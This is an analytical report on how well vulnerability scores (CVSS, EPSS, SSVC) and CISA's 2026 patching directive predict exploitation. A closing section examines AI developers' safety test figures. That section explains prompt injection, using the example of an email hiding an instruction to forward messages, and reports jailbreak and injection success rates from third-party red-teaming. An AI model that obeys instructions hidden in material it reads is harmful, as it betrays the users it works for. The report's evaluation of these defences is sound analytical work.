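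Manion (2017) points out in *Desperately Seeking Severity* that Heartbleed's base score was only 5.0 under version 2. Art Manion managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, a team in Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and belonged to the group that maintains CVSS. Most of the difference from the version 3 score comes from the confidentiality rating. Version 2 took the whole operating system as the target, so analysts rated a leak from one program's memory as a "partial" loss of confidentiality. Under version 3 they rated it "high". If they had chosen "low", the new formula would have given 5.3, the same score NVD gave a flaw in a Cisco product that revealed its operating system and web server version to outsiders.

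### Arithmetic on ordinal ratings

In December 2018 Manion and four colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute published *Towards Improving CVSS*, which argued that the formula had no empirical or theoretical justification. The ratings are ordinal, so sums and products of them have no clear meaning. Manion gave the example of "fastest + fastest" in an interview for TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. The formula's weights put numerical distances between ratings that are only ranked. A network attack, for instance, counts 4.25 times as much towards exploitability as one that requires touching the machine, but nobody measured that ratio.

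The final step, which adds impact and exploitability, is also odd. With an unchanged scope, impact can reach 5.87 but exploitability only 3.89. A flaw that gives full control therefore scores 6.0 even if the attacker needs physical access, an administrator's rights, special preparation and a victim's help. A calculation of expected loss would multiply likelihood by loss and give such a flaw a value near zero. FIRST would still need to explain why the formula adds the two parts, and why in these proportions, even if it replied that severity isn't expected loss.

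The constants came from a fitting exercise. Mell and colleagues write that in 2014 and 2015 members of the CVSS group rated a set of real flaws and labelled each combination of ratings low, medium-low, medium-high, high or critical. They then hired mathematicians to find a formula that would put each combination in the right range of scores. Since there were five labels and only four ranges, the mathematicians could place a medium-low flaw in either low or medium, and a medium-high one in either medium or high. They still couldn't find a formula that fitted perfectly, so the group accepted scores up to 0.5 points outside the intended range. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because the group never published the labelled flaws. Manion told TechTarget that inside the group "we didn't even write it down that well".

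The 0.5 is the furthest that any labelled flaw could fall outside the score range for its label. The high range ends at 8.9, so a flaw labelled high has a deviation of zero if it scores 7.1 and 0.4 if it scores 9.3. Critics have sometimes misread the 0.5 as an ordinary margin of error. For example, CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, part of the case for SSVC, a decision tree that avoids numbers, describes a score of 8.9 as "really 60% high and 40% critical".

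The choice of weights affects how flaws rank as well as their exact scores. If one flaw is at least as bad as another on every rating, it will score at least as high under any weights that follow the order of the rating words. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on the weights, and we can't tell from the words alone which flaw is worse. For example, a flaw that gives full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine scores 7.8, above Heartbleed's 7.5. If the weight for "local" were 0.45 instead of 0.55, which would still put it between "physical" and "adjacent network", the flaw would score 7.4 and rank below Heartbleed.

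Mell and colleagues concede that such arithmetic is usually invalid and that nobody has explained the formula's form, including the 15th power. (Jonathan Spring, the second author, also co-wrote *Towards Improving CVSS*.) They argue that most organisations only want to know how flaws rank, and that a formula may rank flaws well even if its inner workings make no sense, which can be tested. I think this is a fair defence of rankings, but anyone who accepts it has to stop averaging and adding up CVSS scores.

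It also leaves open whose ranking the formula should reproduce. Heartbleed scores 7.5, and so would a flaw that let strangers shut the server down but read nothing. Aitel (2019), in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, calls CVSS a "buggy compression algorithm" that puts complex descriptions on a number line. Manion gives the example of a safety-critical device whose owner would much rather lose secrets than have the device stop. Manion says the equation fixes this trade-off. That is true of the base score, but the environmental score lets users weight each kind of loss differently.

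### How well the formula matches its makers' opinion

To test the formula, Mell and colleagues asked twelve members of the CVSS group, including Spring, to rank 66 combinations of ratings. Of the 2,496 combinations that score above zero, these 66 covered 90% of the flaws in NVD. A program showed each expert two combinations at a time, and the expert chose between much less severe, less severe, equal, more severe and much more severe. Each expert compared each new combination with those already ranked until it had a place in the order. The experts were told to use their own judgement and ignore existing scores. The ranking took them 3.5 hours on average.

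On average, two experts disagreed about 22.5% of pairs and put the two combinations in opposite orders for 14.4%. One expert had pressed the buttons the wrong way round throughout, which was discovered because the answers contradicted everyone else's. Another, who had finished in 43 minutes, offered to redo the task more carefully. The second set of answers differed from the first on 27.9% of pairs, more than the average disagreement between two experts.

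Mell and colleagues merged the twelve rankings by a vote, turning each pair of opposing votes into a single vote for "equal", and got 16 levels of severity. They then looked for the scores closest to CVSS's own that would match the merged ranking. Suppose the experts consider two combinations equally severe and CVSS gives them 7.5 and 7.8. Scoring both 7.65 would match the experts' ranking, so each CVSS score is 0.15 points away from a score that fits.

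Across the 66 combinations, the mean distance was 0.13 points and the maximum was 0.40. These figures come from two different sets of fitted scores, one chosen to keep the mean small and the other to keep the maximum small. With the same set for both, the mean is 0.17 and the maximum is still 0.40. All but one of the combinations were in the right severity band.

This is good evidence that the formula isn't arbitrary, since it puts the common combinations in nearly the order its maintainers would. But the test is lenient, because the experts gave only an order and a rough idea of the gaps, and the scores attributed to them are adjusted CVSS scores. If FIRST subtracted one point from all 66 scores, the distances would stay the same. The test therefore can't show that 9.8 is the right score for any combination, or that "critical" should begin at 9.0.

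It also did not cover the other 2,430 combinations, which have probably become more important. Bitsight's *CVSS Is a Little Bit of Risk* (2025) counts 1,042 different combinations among the 40,547 flaws published so far that year, and the 150 most common combinations account for more than 90% of the flaws.

A more basic limitation is that the experts' opinions may be wrong. They maintain CVSS, so they knew its scores well, whatever their instructions, and their task involved no data on attacks or losses. Any group whose members broadly agreed could fit a formula to their opinions and pass the same test, even if those opinions were mistaken. Testing whether severity scores track harm requires a record of what attackers did.

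### How consistently people choose the words

The maintainers compared combinations of ratings that had already been chosen. In ordinary use, an analyst has to choose the ratings, typically in about five minutes. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 active CVSS users, who had used it for 6.5 years on average. Each participant rated four flaws from short descriptions. The researchers focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope because experienced analysts had told them that these ratings caused arguments.

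Two of the flaws, one in Adobe Acrobat and one in the Chrome browser, let an attacker run code on a victim's computer with a doctored PDF. FIRST's published examples give the attack vector as local for Acrobat and network for Chrome. The distinction depends largely on whether the flawed program receives the document over the network itself or gets it from another program. About 60% of participants agreed with FIRST about Acrobat, and about 70% about Chrome.

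Raters did worse on scope. For each of the five flaws on which Wunder and colleagues examined it, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% "changed", although the correct answer was "changed" for two of the flaws and "unchanged" for three. Their answers therefore carried almost no information about the flaw. One participant said that asking ten people would get you "10 coin tosses". Allodi (2020) left scope out of an earlier experiment on raters' accuracy because even the designers of CVSS disagreed about it.

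These disagreements can change the score considerably. With FIRST's ratings, the Acrobat flaw scores 7.8. Changing only the scope raises the score to 8.6, changing only the attack vector raises it to 8.8, and changing both raises it to 9.6, which is critical. Some people also choose ratings to get the score they want. One participant wanted a low score for a minor weakness and got it by claiming that the attacker needed physical access.

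Neither years of using CVSS nor attendance at a FIRST training course was associated with more correct answers. People who used the official documents during assessments did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in correctness, and Wunder and colleagues blamed the definitions more than the people applying them.

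Nine months later, 59 of the participants re-rated two of the flaws they had rated before, along with two new ones as distractors. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity rating of at least one flaw. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, with 27 going up and 24 going down. This near balance looks more like inconsistency than people becoming stricter with experience, which would have moved most of the changed ratings up.

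The survey probably overstates how inconsistent everyday scores are. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose troublesome cases, and participants had less information than analysts usually do. More than half said that colleagues always or often reviewed their scores at work. Two of the four cases in the follow-up involved missing precautions, such as a server that fails to hide its version number, which some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities at all. But those cases don't explain the inconsistency, since people changed their severity rating in 26 of 59 repeats for the missing precautions and 25 of 59 for the ordinary flaws. The makers of any scale that relies on human ratings, including the draft CJS scale for jailbreaks, could run a similar retest with little effort.

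Even so, 80% of participants found CVSS useful for assessing vulnerabilities (three quarters elsewhere in the paper), although 85% found it inconsistent. These views are compatible, because it is useful to know that an attack needs no account and no help from the victim, however reliable the final score is. Participants valued CVSS as a common language for telling customers how bad a flaw was, and one liked it "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring. The survey excluded people who had stopped using CVSS, who would presumably have been less favourable.

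### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 of CVSS replaced the formula with a table of scores. The CVSS group built the table by sorting the possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, asking experts to compare the sets, and spreading the resulting order over the scale from 0 to 10, with small adjustments for differences within a set. This answers much of the objection to doing arithmetic on ordinal ratings, because the experts' comparisons now determine the order directly. But the scores are still based on opinions about severity and have not been tested against harm.

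The new version also removed scope. Analysts now rate each kind of loss twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems the attack reaches, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* describes. They therefore rate six losses instead of three, which gives them more to disagree about. User interaction now has three options (none, passive and active) instead of two, which should help with a dispute about websites where an attacker has planted malicious code. FIRST's rule was that merely visiting such a page counted as interaction, but only 58% of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey applied it. Such a visit now counts as passive interaction. The survey covered version 3.1, so it can't show whether consistency has improved.

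Another aim was to stop people relying on the base score alone. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score assumes the "reasonable worst case" across all the places where a product might run, and users can adjust it to their own circumstances. In Manion's figures for flaws that CERT/CC scored under version 2, 47% were high on the base ratings alone, but only 8% were high after CERT/CC added the temporal and environmental ratings. Yet only 55% of the people Wunder and colleagues surveyed used these optional ratings at work. Version 4.0 labels a score without them CVSS-B, to remind readers that those ratings are missing. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also lists supplemental ratings, such as danger to people and how easily attackers could automate an attack, but these don't alter the score.

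Evidence about attacks still has a limited effect. In version 3.1, the temporal score is the base score multiplied by factors no greater than 1. If the only exploit code is a demonstration, the factor is 0.94 and a 9.8 becomes 9.3. The factor is 1 if a worm is spreading through the flaw, but also if nobody has entered any information. Manion complained that this makes it impossible to distinguish the few flaws known to be under attack from nearly all the others. Version 4.0 replaced the temporal ratings with a single threat rating, but if an analyst leaves it blank, the calculation still assumes that attackers are exploiting the flaw.

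## Attack records: how well scores predict exploitation, and what US agencies now use

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) counted 192,035 published vulnerabilities at the end of 2022 and found recorded attacks on only 12,243 of them, or 6.4%, over six and a half years. Research cited in the paper found that the typical company fixed about 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. If severity scores reliably ranked the exploited vulnerabilities first, that pace might be good enough, and the weak theoretical basis of CVSS would matter much less.

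### Coverage and efficiency

A rule for choosing what to fix, such as "everything that scores 7 or more", can miss flaws that attackers use, and it can waste effort on flaws that they ignore. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, and attackers will exploit 50 of them next month:

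| Rule (invented numbers) | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 7 or more | 600 | 42 | 84% | 7% |
| Score of 9 or more | 150 | 18 | 36% | 12% |
| On a list of known attacks | 20 | 12 | 24% | 60% |
| 600 flaws picked at random | 600 | 30 | 60% | 5% |

Someone who picks 60% of the flaws at random will, on average, cover 60% of the exploited ones, so the first rule's 84% is less impressive than it looks. Raising the cutoff from 7 to 9 improves efficiency but lowers coverage, and the best balance depends on how many repairs the company can make. Neither measure includes harm, so missing a flaw that shuts down a hospital counts the same as missing one that defaces a website.

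### CVSS against Symantec's records

*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) tested CVSS with a case-control study, a design borrowed from medicine. To find out whether smoking is linked to lung cancer, for example, researchers can compare smoking rates among patients with the disease and similar people without it. In this study, the equivalent of the patients was a set of 1,277 vulnerabilities that the antivirus company Symantec had found in viruses and network attacks, and the equivalent of smoking was a CVSS score of 6 or more.

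For comparison, they drew 400 random samples from the 49,599 flaws in NVD, choosing flaws with impact ratings like those in Symantec's records. Median sensitivity (the medical term for coverage) was 91.88%. Median specificity, the share of unexploited flaws that scored below 6, was 23.82%, so about three-quarters of unexploited flaws typically scored 6 or higher.

In a typical sample, attackers had exploited 48 of the 960 flaws that scored 6 or more and four of the 289 that scored less. The rule thus selects 77% of all flaws to cover 92% of the exploited ones, with an efficiency of 5%. Part of this weakness comes from the study's design, which compares exploited flaws with others of similar impact. Because impact ratings go into the CVSS score, this matching removes one of the differences that could have separated the two groups' scores. Without the matching, specificity was higher, at 44.4%,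 but sensitivity was lower, at 78.7%.

CVSS scores carry some information about exploitation, but they are a poor way to shorten a list on which three flaws in four score 6 or more. In the figures Allodi and Massacci use, attackers exploited 1.4% of low-scoring flaws and 5% of the others, which made a low-scoring flaw 72% less likely to be exploited. Allodi and Massacci conclude that fixing a flaw just because of its high score brings a negligible reduction in risk. They compare the difference between the two rates, about 3.5 percentage points, with a figure of 43% for seat belts. Seat-belt figures normally give the proportional reduction in deaths, so the 72% is the closer equivalent.

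A flaw's presence in the exploit kits that criminals sell predicted attacks much better than its score did. These kits try several exploits on each visitor to a website. Three quarters of the flaws in the kits also appeared in Symantec's attack records, compared with 4% of other flaws with a published demonstration exploit and 2% of the rest of NVD.

### EPSS: forecasting attacks directly

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), developed by a group under FIRST, estimates the probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Version 3, described in a paper by Jacobs and colleagues, used 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, including its age, its vendor, its CVSS ratings, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published exploit code. A program fitted 65 decision trees to past attacks in sequence, each tree correcting errors left by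 the earlier ones. The scores change daily, so a flaw's probability can jump when an exploit appears on the web.

Jacobs and colleagues compared the scores as they stood on 1 December 2022 with the attacks that sensors recorded over the next 30 days:

| Rule | Share of all flaws selected | Coverage | Coverage ÷ share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | 1.4 |
| EPSS version 3, 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% | 11 |
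| CVSS 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 2.2 |
| EPSS version 3, same effort | about 15% | 90.4% | 6 |
| Listed in the KEV catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 12 |

The last column would be 1 for a random choice. Fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have meant about 110,000 repairs, while EPSS gave the same coverage with fewer than 14,000. With the effort held at about 28,000 repairs, the efficiency was 6.1% for CVSS and 24.1% for EPSS. (These percentages imply about 5,100 exploited flaws in the CVSS comparison and 7,500 in the EPSS one, so the two may not have used quite the same data. The gap in coverage is too wide for this to explain it.)

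Because an EPSS score is a probability, anyone with attack records can check it. About one in five flaws with a score of 0.2 should come under attack within the month. Jacobs and colleagues found a close match between forecasts and outcomes, with a Brier score of 0.0162. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none), so lower is better. The score is so low partly because only about 4% of the flaws came under attack that month. Giving every flaw a probability of 4% would produce a Brier score of about 0.04. A CVSS score of 9.8 can't be checked this way because it isn't a forecast.

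The current version of EPSS is version 5. Jacobs (2025) announced version 4 in March 2025 in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* dates the release of version 5 to 15 June 2026 and reports a 23% improvement over version 4. Empirical Security generates the official scores that FIRST publishes, so this figure is the developer's own.

EPSS's makers also ran the 2023 test, and the task was fairly easy. Sensors recorded attacks on almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022 alone, but on only 12,243 in the whole six and a half years, so most of the flaws attacked in a given month had probably been attacked before. The model had learned from the previous year's attacks on many of the same flaws. Much of its success may therefore have come from forecasting that existing attacks would continue. Such forecasts are useful to a company with years of unpatched software, but the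 test is weak evidence that EPSS can predict which newly published flaws will be attacked.

### Thirteen exploited Microsoft flaws

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 newer flaws from Microsoft's monthly security updates of April to July 2024. The Exploitability Index is an academic score based on a neural network's analysis of a flaw's description and the product's history of exploitation. To identify which flaws attackers had used, the study checked the KEV catalogue, the US cyber agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, which contained 13 of the 600.

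Of the 13 exploited flaws, 12 had a CVSS score of at least 7. Nine had an EPSS probability below 0.1, one had a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, and three had no EPSS score. Koscinski and colleagues conclude that CVSS flagged exploited flaws more consistently. Its coverage was higher, but more than half of the 600 flaws had a CVSS score of 7 or more, so its efficiency was below 4%. Only two flaws had an EPSS probability of 0.7 or more, and one of them was exploited, so EPSS had an efficiency of 50% and a coverage of 8% at that threshold. With so few exploited flaws, none of these percentages is precise.

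The four systems ranked the flaws very differently, and only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. Ties made some of the rankings hard to use. So many flaws shared a CVSS score that the "top 20" contained 198 of them.

Koscinski and colleagues then checked all 1,226 flaws in the KEV catalogue against the EPSS scores from the start of each month. For 275 of them, or 22.4%, there was no EPSS score before CISA listed the flaw. Only 244, or 19.9%, had ever reached 0.5 by then. SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025), a post on a security blog, reports a similar gap for 2025, when about 83% of 245 new KEV entries had an EPSS score at the time of decision. (KBY Technologies puts that year's additions at 224.)

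Some missing scores are unavoidable, since EPSS covers only published CVEs and attackers sometimes use a flaw before anyone else knows about it. The 0.5 cutoff is also harsh. In the 2023 test, a cutoff of 0.088 was enough for 82% coverage, and a flaw with a 20% chance of attack within a month surely deserves prompt attention. But a lower cutoff wouldn't have helped much with the Microsoft flaws, because so many scored below 0.1. The historical scores end in December 2024, so they can't show how versions 4 and 5 perform.

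### A comparison on a power network

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, September 2026) compared four scoring systems on a simplified reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in December 2015. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner, a proprietary score from Lockheed Martin, where three of the authors work.

EPSS and IronMiner ranked the 113 flaws with complete CVSS scores fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Both correlated only moderately with CVSS. SSVC correlated weakly with the other systems. In the full data set, it put 621 of 659 records in its lowest category. CVSS version 3 and IronMiner had the same average score, 7.55, although they ranked the flaws differently.

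Hellsten and colleagues did not check the rankings against attacks, so the study shows that the choice of system matters but not which one to choose. They nevertheless suggest ways of combining the systems, including this formula:

priority = CVSS × (SSVC ÷ 10) × (1 + EPSS)

SSVC results are words, so the formula uses 2 for the lowest category, "track", and 10 for the highest, "act". A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8, an SSVC result of "track" and an EPSS score of 0.03 gets a priority of 2.0. If an attack became certain, the EPSS score would rise to 1 and the priority to 3.9. If the SSVC result were "act" instead and the EPSS score stayed at 0.03, the priority would be 10.1. The numbers chosen by hand for the SSVC categories therefore affect the priority much more than the measured probability of attack does. Hellsten and colleagues call the formula a heuristic that nobody has validated. Like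 the older CVSS formulas, it does arithmetic on ranked categories.

### What the attack records leave out

All these tests treat some record of attacks as the truth. Most of the sensors behind EPSS detect an attack by its signature, a known pattern in the data, so they miss attacks for which nobody has written one. They also detect attacks that arrive over a network better than attacks by someone who already has access to the machine. Symantec's records had a similar gap. Allodi and Massacci warn that a general antivirus product is less likely to detect a targeted attack on one organisation, and that their results don't apply to such attacks.

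The records also define exploitation differently. EPSS counts any recorded attempt, even if it fails or the targeted machine doesn't have the flaw. By that standard, Jacobs counts around 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month, about ten times as many as the KEV catalogue held in Koscinski and colleagues' study. Yet only 53.2% of the flaws in KEV drew a recorded attempt in December 2022. Attackers may have stopped using the others, or the sensors may have missed the attempts. Missed attempts could partly explain the low EPSS scores for Microsoft's exploited flaws. If spies use a Windows flaw against a few embassies, an investigator may report it to CISA although no sensor records it. A low EPSS score would then understate the danger, even though it accurately predicted what the sensors would record.

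runZero's *KEVology* finds that an attacker could immediately use only 32% of KEV entries for initial access, which means getting into a network from outside. Ready-made exploit tools often circulate for days, weeks or even years before CISA adds the flaw to KEV.

Scores can also change the outcomes that researchers use to test them. Suppose that, if nobody patched anything, attackers would exploit 20 of 100 critical flaws and 20 of 400 lesser ones. Companies rush to patch the critical flaws because of their scores, and attackers give up on 15 of the 20 they would have exploited. The recorded exploitation rate is then 5% in both groups, so the score looks worthless, even though the critical flaws would have been four times as likely to be exploited without patching.

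This effect is probably too small to explain why CVSS predicts exploitation poorly. The EPSS data include attempts against patched machines, so patching removes an attack from the record only if it leads attackers to stop trying. Patching is also far from complete. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites a Verizon report in which organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The data may also be biased in favour of CVSS. If engineers write signatures for high-scoring flaws first, the sensors will detect more of the attacks on those flaws.

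None of these tests refutes CVSS as a measure of severity, because a flaw can be severe even if nobody attacks it. Testing whether CVSS measures severity would require data on how much damage each exploited flaw caused, and Koscinski and colleagues list the lack of such data as a major barrier to research. Even so, the attack records are far better than any record of outcomes available for AI models.

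### SSVC: an action instead of a score

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where several critics of the CVSS formula worked, developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019. SSVC uses decision trees instead of arithmetic. An analyst answers a few questions, each with two or three permitted answers, and follows the branches to an action. Anyone who disagrees with a result can see which answer led to it. Software makers, the organisations that run the software and the bodies that coordinate disclosure each have their own tree because they make different decisions.

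CISA's version, as Koscinski and colleagues describe it, is based on whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw or a demonstration exploit exists, whether they could automate the attack, whether they would gain partial or total control, and how badly the organisation's work and the public would suffer. The 36 combinations of answers lead to one of four actions, from "track" (fix the flaw on the normal schedule) to "act" (fix it as soon as possible and involve the organisation's leaders).

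The answer about the organisation's work can greatly change SSVC's recommendation. When Koscinski and colleagues set it to "low", none of the 13 exploited Microsoft flaws reached "act", and five stayed at "track". At "medium", eight reached "act", and at "high", all 13 did. SSVC is designed this way so that a hospital and a stationery shop can get different instructions for the same flaw. But these results can't show that SSVC predicts exploitation, because the researchers used KEV listing both to answer the question about active exploitation and to test the recommendations.

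### The directive of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, which US federal civilian agencies must follow. It replaced BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01. According to Automox, a company that sells patching software, BOD 19-02 gave agencies 15 days to fix flaws that CVSS rated critical on internet-facing systems. BOD 22-01 created the KEV catalogue in 2021 and, according to Tenable, allowed two weeks to fix newer entries and six months to fix older ones. The new directive uses neither CVSS nor EPSS. One reason CISA (2026) gives is that artificial intelligence may shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack.

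The deadline for each flaw on each machine depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- Does exploitation give total control, as opposed to partial control?

The agency answers the first question, and CISA publishes answers to the others. The 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* fit into a smaller table:

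| In KEV? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Exposed machine | Unexposed machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
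| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |

The forensic check is a search for signs that an attacker has already broken in, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

Suppose an agency runs the same remote-support program on two machines. Anyone on the internet can reach the first, but only people on the office network can reach the second. A researcher reports a flaw in the program that gives an attacker total control, but the attack can't be automated. CISA knows of no attacks that use the flaw. The agency has 14 days to fix the first machine and can leave the second until its next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

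A week later, CISA learns of an attack and adds the flaw to KEV. The agency that runs the machines now has three days to fix the first one and check it for intruders, and 14 days to fix the second. If it takes the first machine off the internet, the 14-day deadline applies to that machine too. If attackers found a way to automate the attack, the agency would have three days to fix both machines and check them for intruders, whether or not they were exposed to the internet. The flaw's CVSS base score would be the same on both machines throughout.

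Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires cloud providers to adopt matching rules by that date.

### What remains unvalidated

CISA tried the rule on the vulnerabilities at one large agency. According to Tenable, only 1% of them fell into the three-day category and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. These figures measure how much urgent work the rule creates but not its coverage, because they don't include how many of the deferred flaws attackers later exploited. Picking 1% of flaws at random for urgent repair would create just as little urgent work.

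CISA could test the rule on past data by answering the four questions with the information available on some date in 2025, working out each deadline and counting how many flaws attackers exploited before it passed. The test would need records other than KEV, for the same reason that KEV could not be used to test SSVC. Trying different deadlines would also be worthwhile, since an attacker who strikes within hours of disclosure will beat both a three-day limit and a 14-day one. Automox says CISA has promised to review the deadlines every year.

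The answers to the questions also need checking. According to the directive, CISA publishes answers for every CVE. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, says that only 45.8% of CVEs have them, so agencies must judge automation and impact themselves for the rest. Garrity works at VulnCheck, which sells its own answers. Analysts who disagree about CVSS ratings may well disagree about these answers too. Having only two possible answers leaves less room for disagreement, but changing a single answer can move a deadline from 14 days to three.

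Much depends on KEV, which often lists a flaw only after exploit tools have circulated for some time. In the example above, the unexposed machine could wait for its next upgrade unless CISA learned of an attack first.

Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* objects that the directive treats each flaw separately, while attackers use several in sequence. An intruder might enter through an exposed machine and then use a minor flaw on an internal one to reach the payroll records. The directive would give the minor flaw a relaxed deadline, although the attack depends on it. CVSS base scores are also limited by rating each flaw separately.

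The directive also drops SSVC's question about the organisation's work, so the payroll server and the lobby screen get the same deadline if they have the same flaw and neither is exposed. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it removes the answer that most affected the results for the 13 Microsoft flaws.

Even specialists have misread CERT/CC's table. Tenable's guide says that agencies must fix any KEV-listed flaw that gives attackers total control, and run a forensic check, within three days. The table allows 14 days if the machine is unexposed and attackers can't automate the attack. Automox says that if attackers can automate the attack, a KEV-listed flaw that gives total control has a longer deadline on an unexposed machine, but the table gives three days whether or not the machine is exposed. Agencies that rely on Automox's account could patch unexposed machines too late.

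## Published documents: how AI developers summarise their safety tests

The new US patching rule is based on facts about each flaw that outsiders can dispute, such as whether anyone has exploited it. Outsiders can check much less of what an AI developer reports about its own model, because the developer usually picks the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks more requests about biology and hacking, while Mythos is available to vetted organisations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, summarises the GPT-6 Astra system card in seven points. Google publishes its full results in safety reports and a summary in each model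 card, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*.

Most of the safety figures in such documents are of five kinds:

| Kind of figure | Example | Based on | Who chose the tests or criteria | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 94.67% harmless answers from Fable 5.1 | Harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Attack success | 0.1% success at the first attempt against Fable 5.1 | 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios | Gray Swan, a security company | Gray Swan |
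| Averaged behaviour score | Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 | About 4,100 test sessions per model | Anthropic | Another Claude model |
| Capability band | "Critical" cyber capability for GPT-6 Astra | A written definition | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Verbal risk level | "Low" risk of catastrophe from misaligned models | An argument with eight main claims | Anthropic | Anthropic |

### Harmless answers to harmful requests

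Anthropic counts an answer as harmless if it doesn't help with the harm the user asked for. The 94.67% rate is for programmers who connect to the model directly. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, the model also receives a system prompt (standing instructions, some of them about safety), and the rate rises to 99.53%. The same model therefore fails about eleven times as often when programmers connect to it directly. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate of the five Claude models Anthropic compares, but on the website it is 0.01 percentage points behind the best.

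Anthropic ran both tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as the programs that screen conversations as they happen, so neither rate exactly reflects what customers get.

The rate also gives every failure the same weight. In one case the model declined to name a dose for an injection, but described in detail how to inject more safely. Many of the failed answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic grades conservatively and counted them as failures because they included practical detail. Requests about illegal drugs account for most of the almost two-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. In a separate test on child safety, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of requests. A parent or a drugs charity would learn more from the rate for their own subject than from the overall figure.

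Anthropic reports a margin of ±0.73 points for Fable 5.1's 94.67% and ±0.16 for Opus 5's figure, but doesn't define either margin in the table. If these are ordinary 95% margins and the answers are independent, they imply about 3,600 answers from Fable 5.1 and 53,000 from Opus 5. Such margins account for chance variation among prompts like these, but not for the possibility that real users ask for harmful things in ways Anthropic's staff didn't think of.

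Pass rates from different companies are rarely comparable. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is lower than Anthropic's 94.67%, but OpenAI's testers used tricks designed to defeat the safeguards, whereas Anthropic's requests were plainly harmful.

### Attacks on one model that another model answers

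In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. An email might contain an invisible instruction to forward last month's messages to a stranger. Gray Swan took its 1,804 attacks from public competitions and chose ones that worked against many models. It estimated that an attacker would have a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 on the first attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15 attempts.

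Anthropic doesn't give a margin of error for these rates in its discussion, but it does give the raw numbers, five successes in 7,124 attempts. It also leaves out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to them. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes some older models.

The rate for "Fable 5.1" partly measures a different model. When one of Anthropic's screening programs flags a request as possibly involving hacking, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of attempts in Gray Swan's test. In a separate test on programming tasks, where an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts, but never on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

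Customers would get the same handover, so 9.26% is a sensible figure for them, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know whether training had made the new model more resistant. The same test also gives a much worse figure, 78%, for the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once (31 of 40).

### Averages from automated audits

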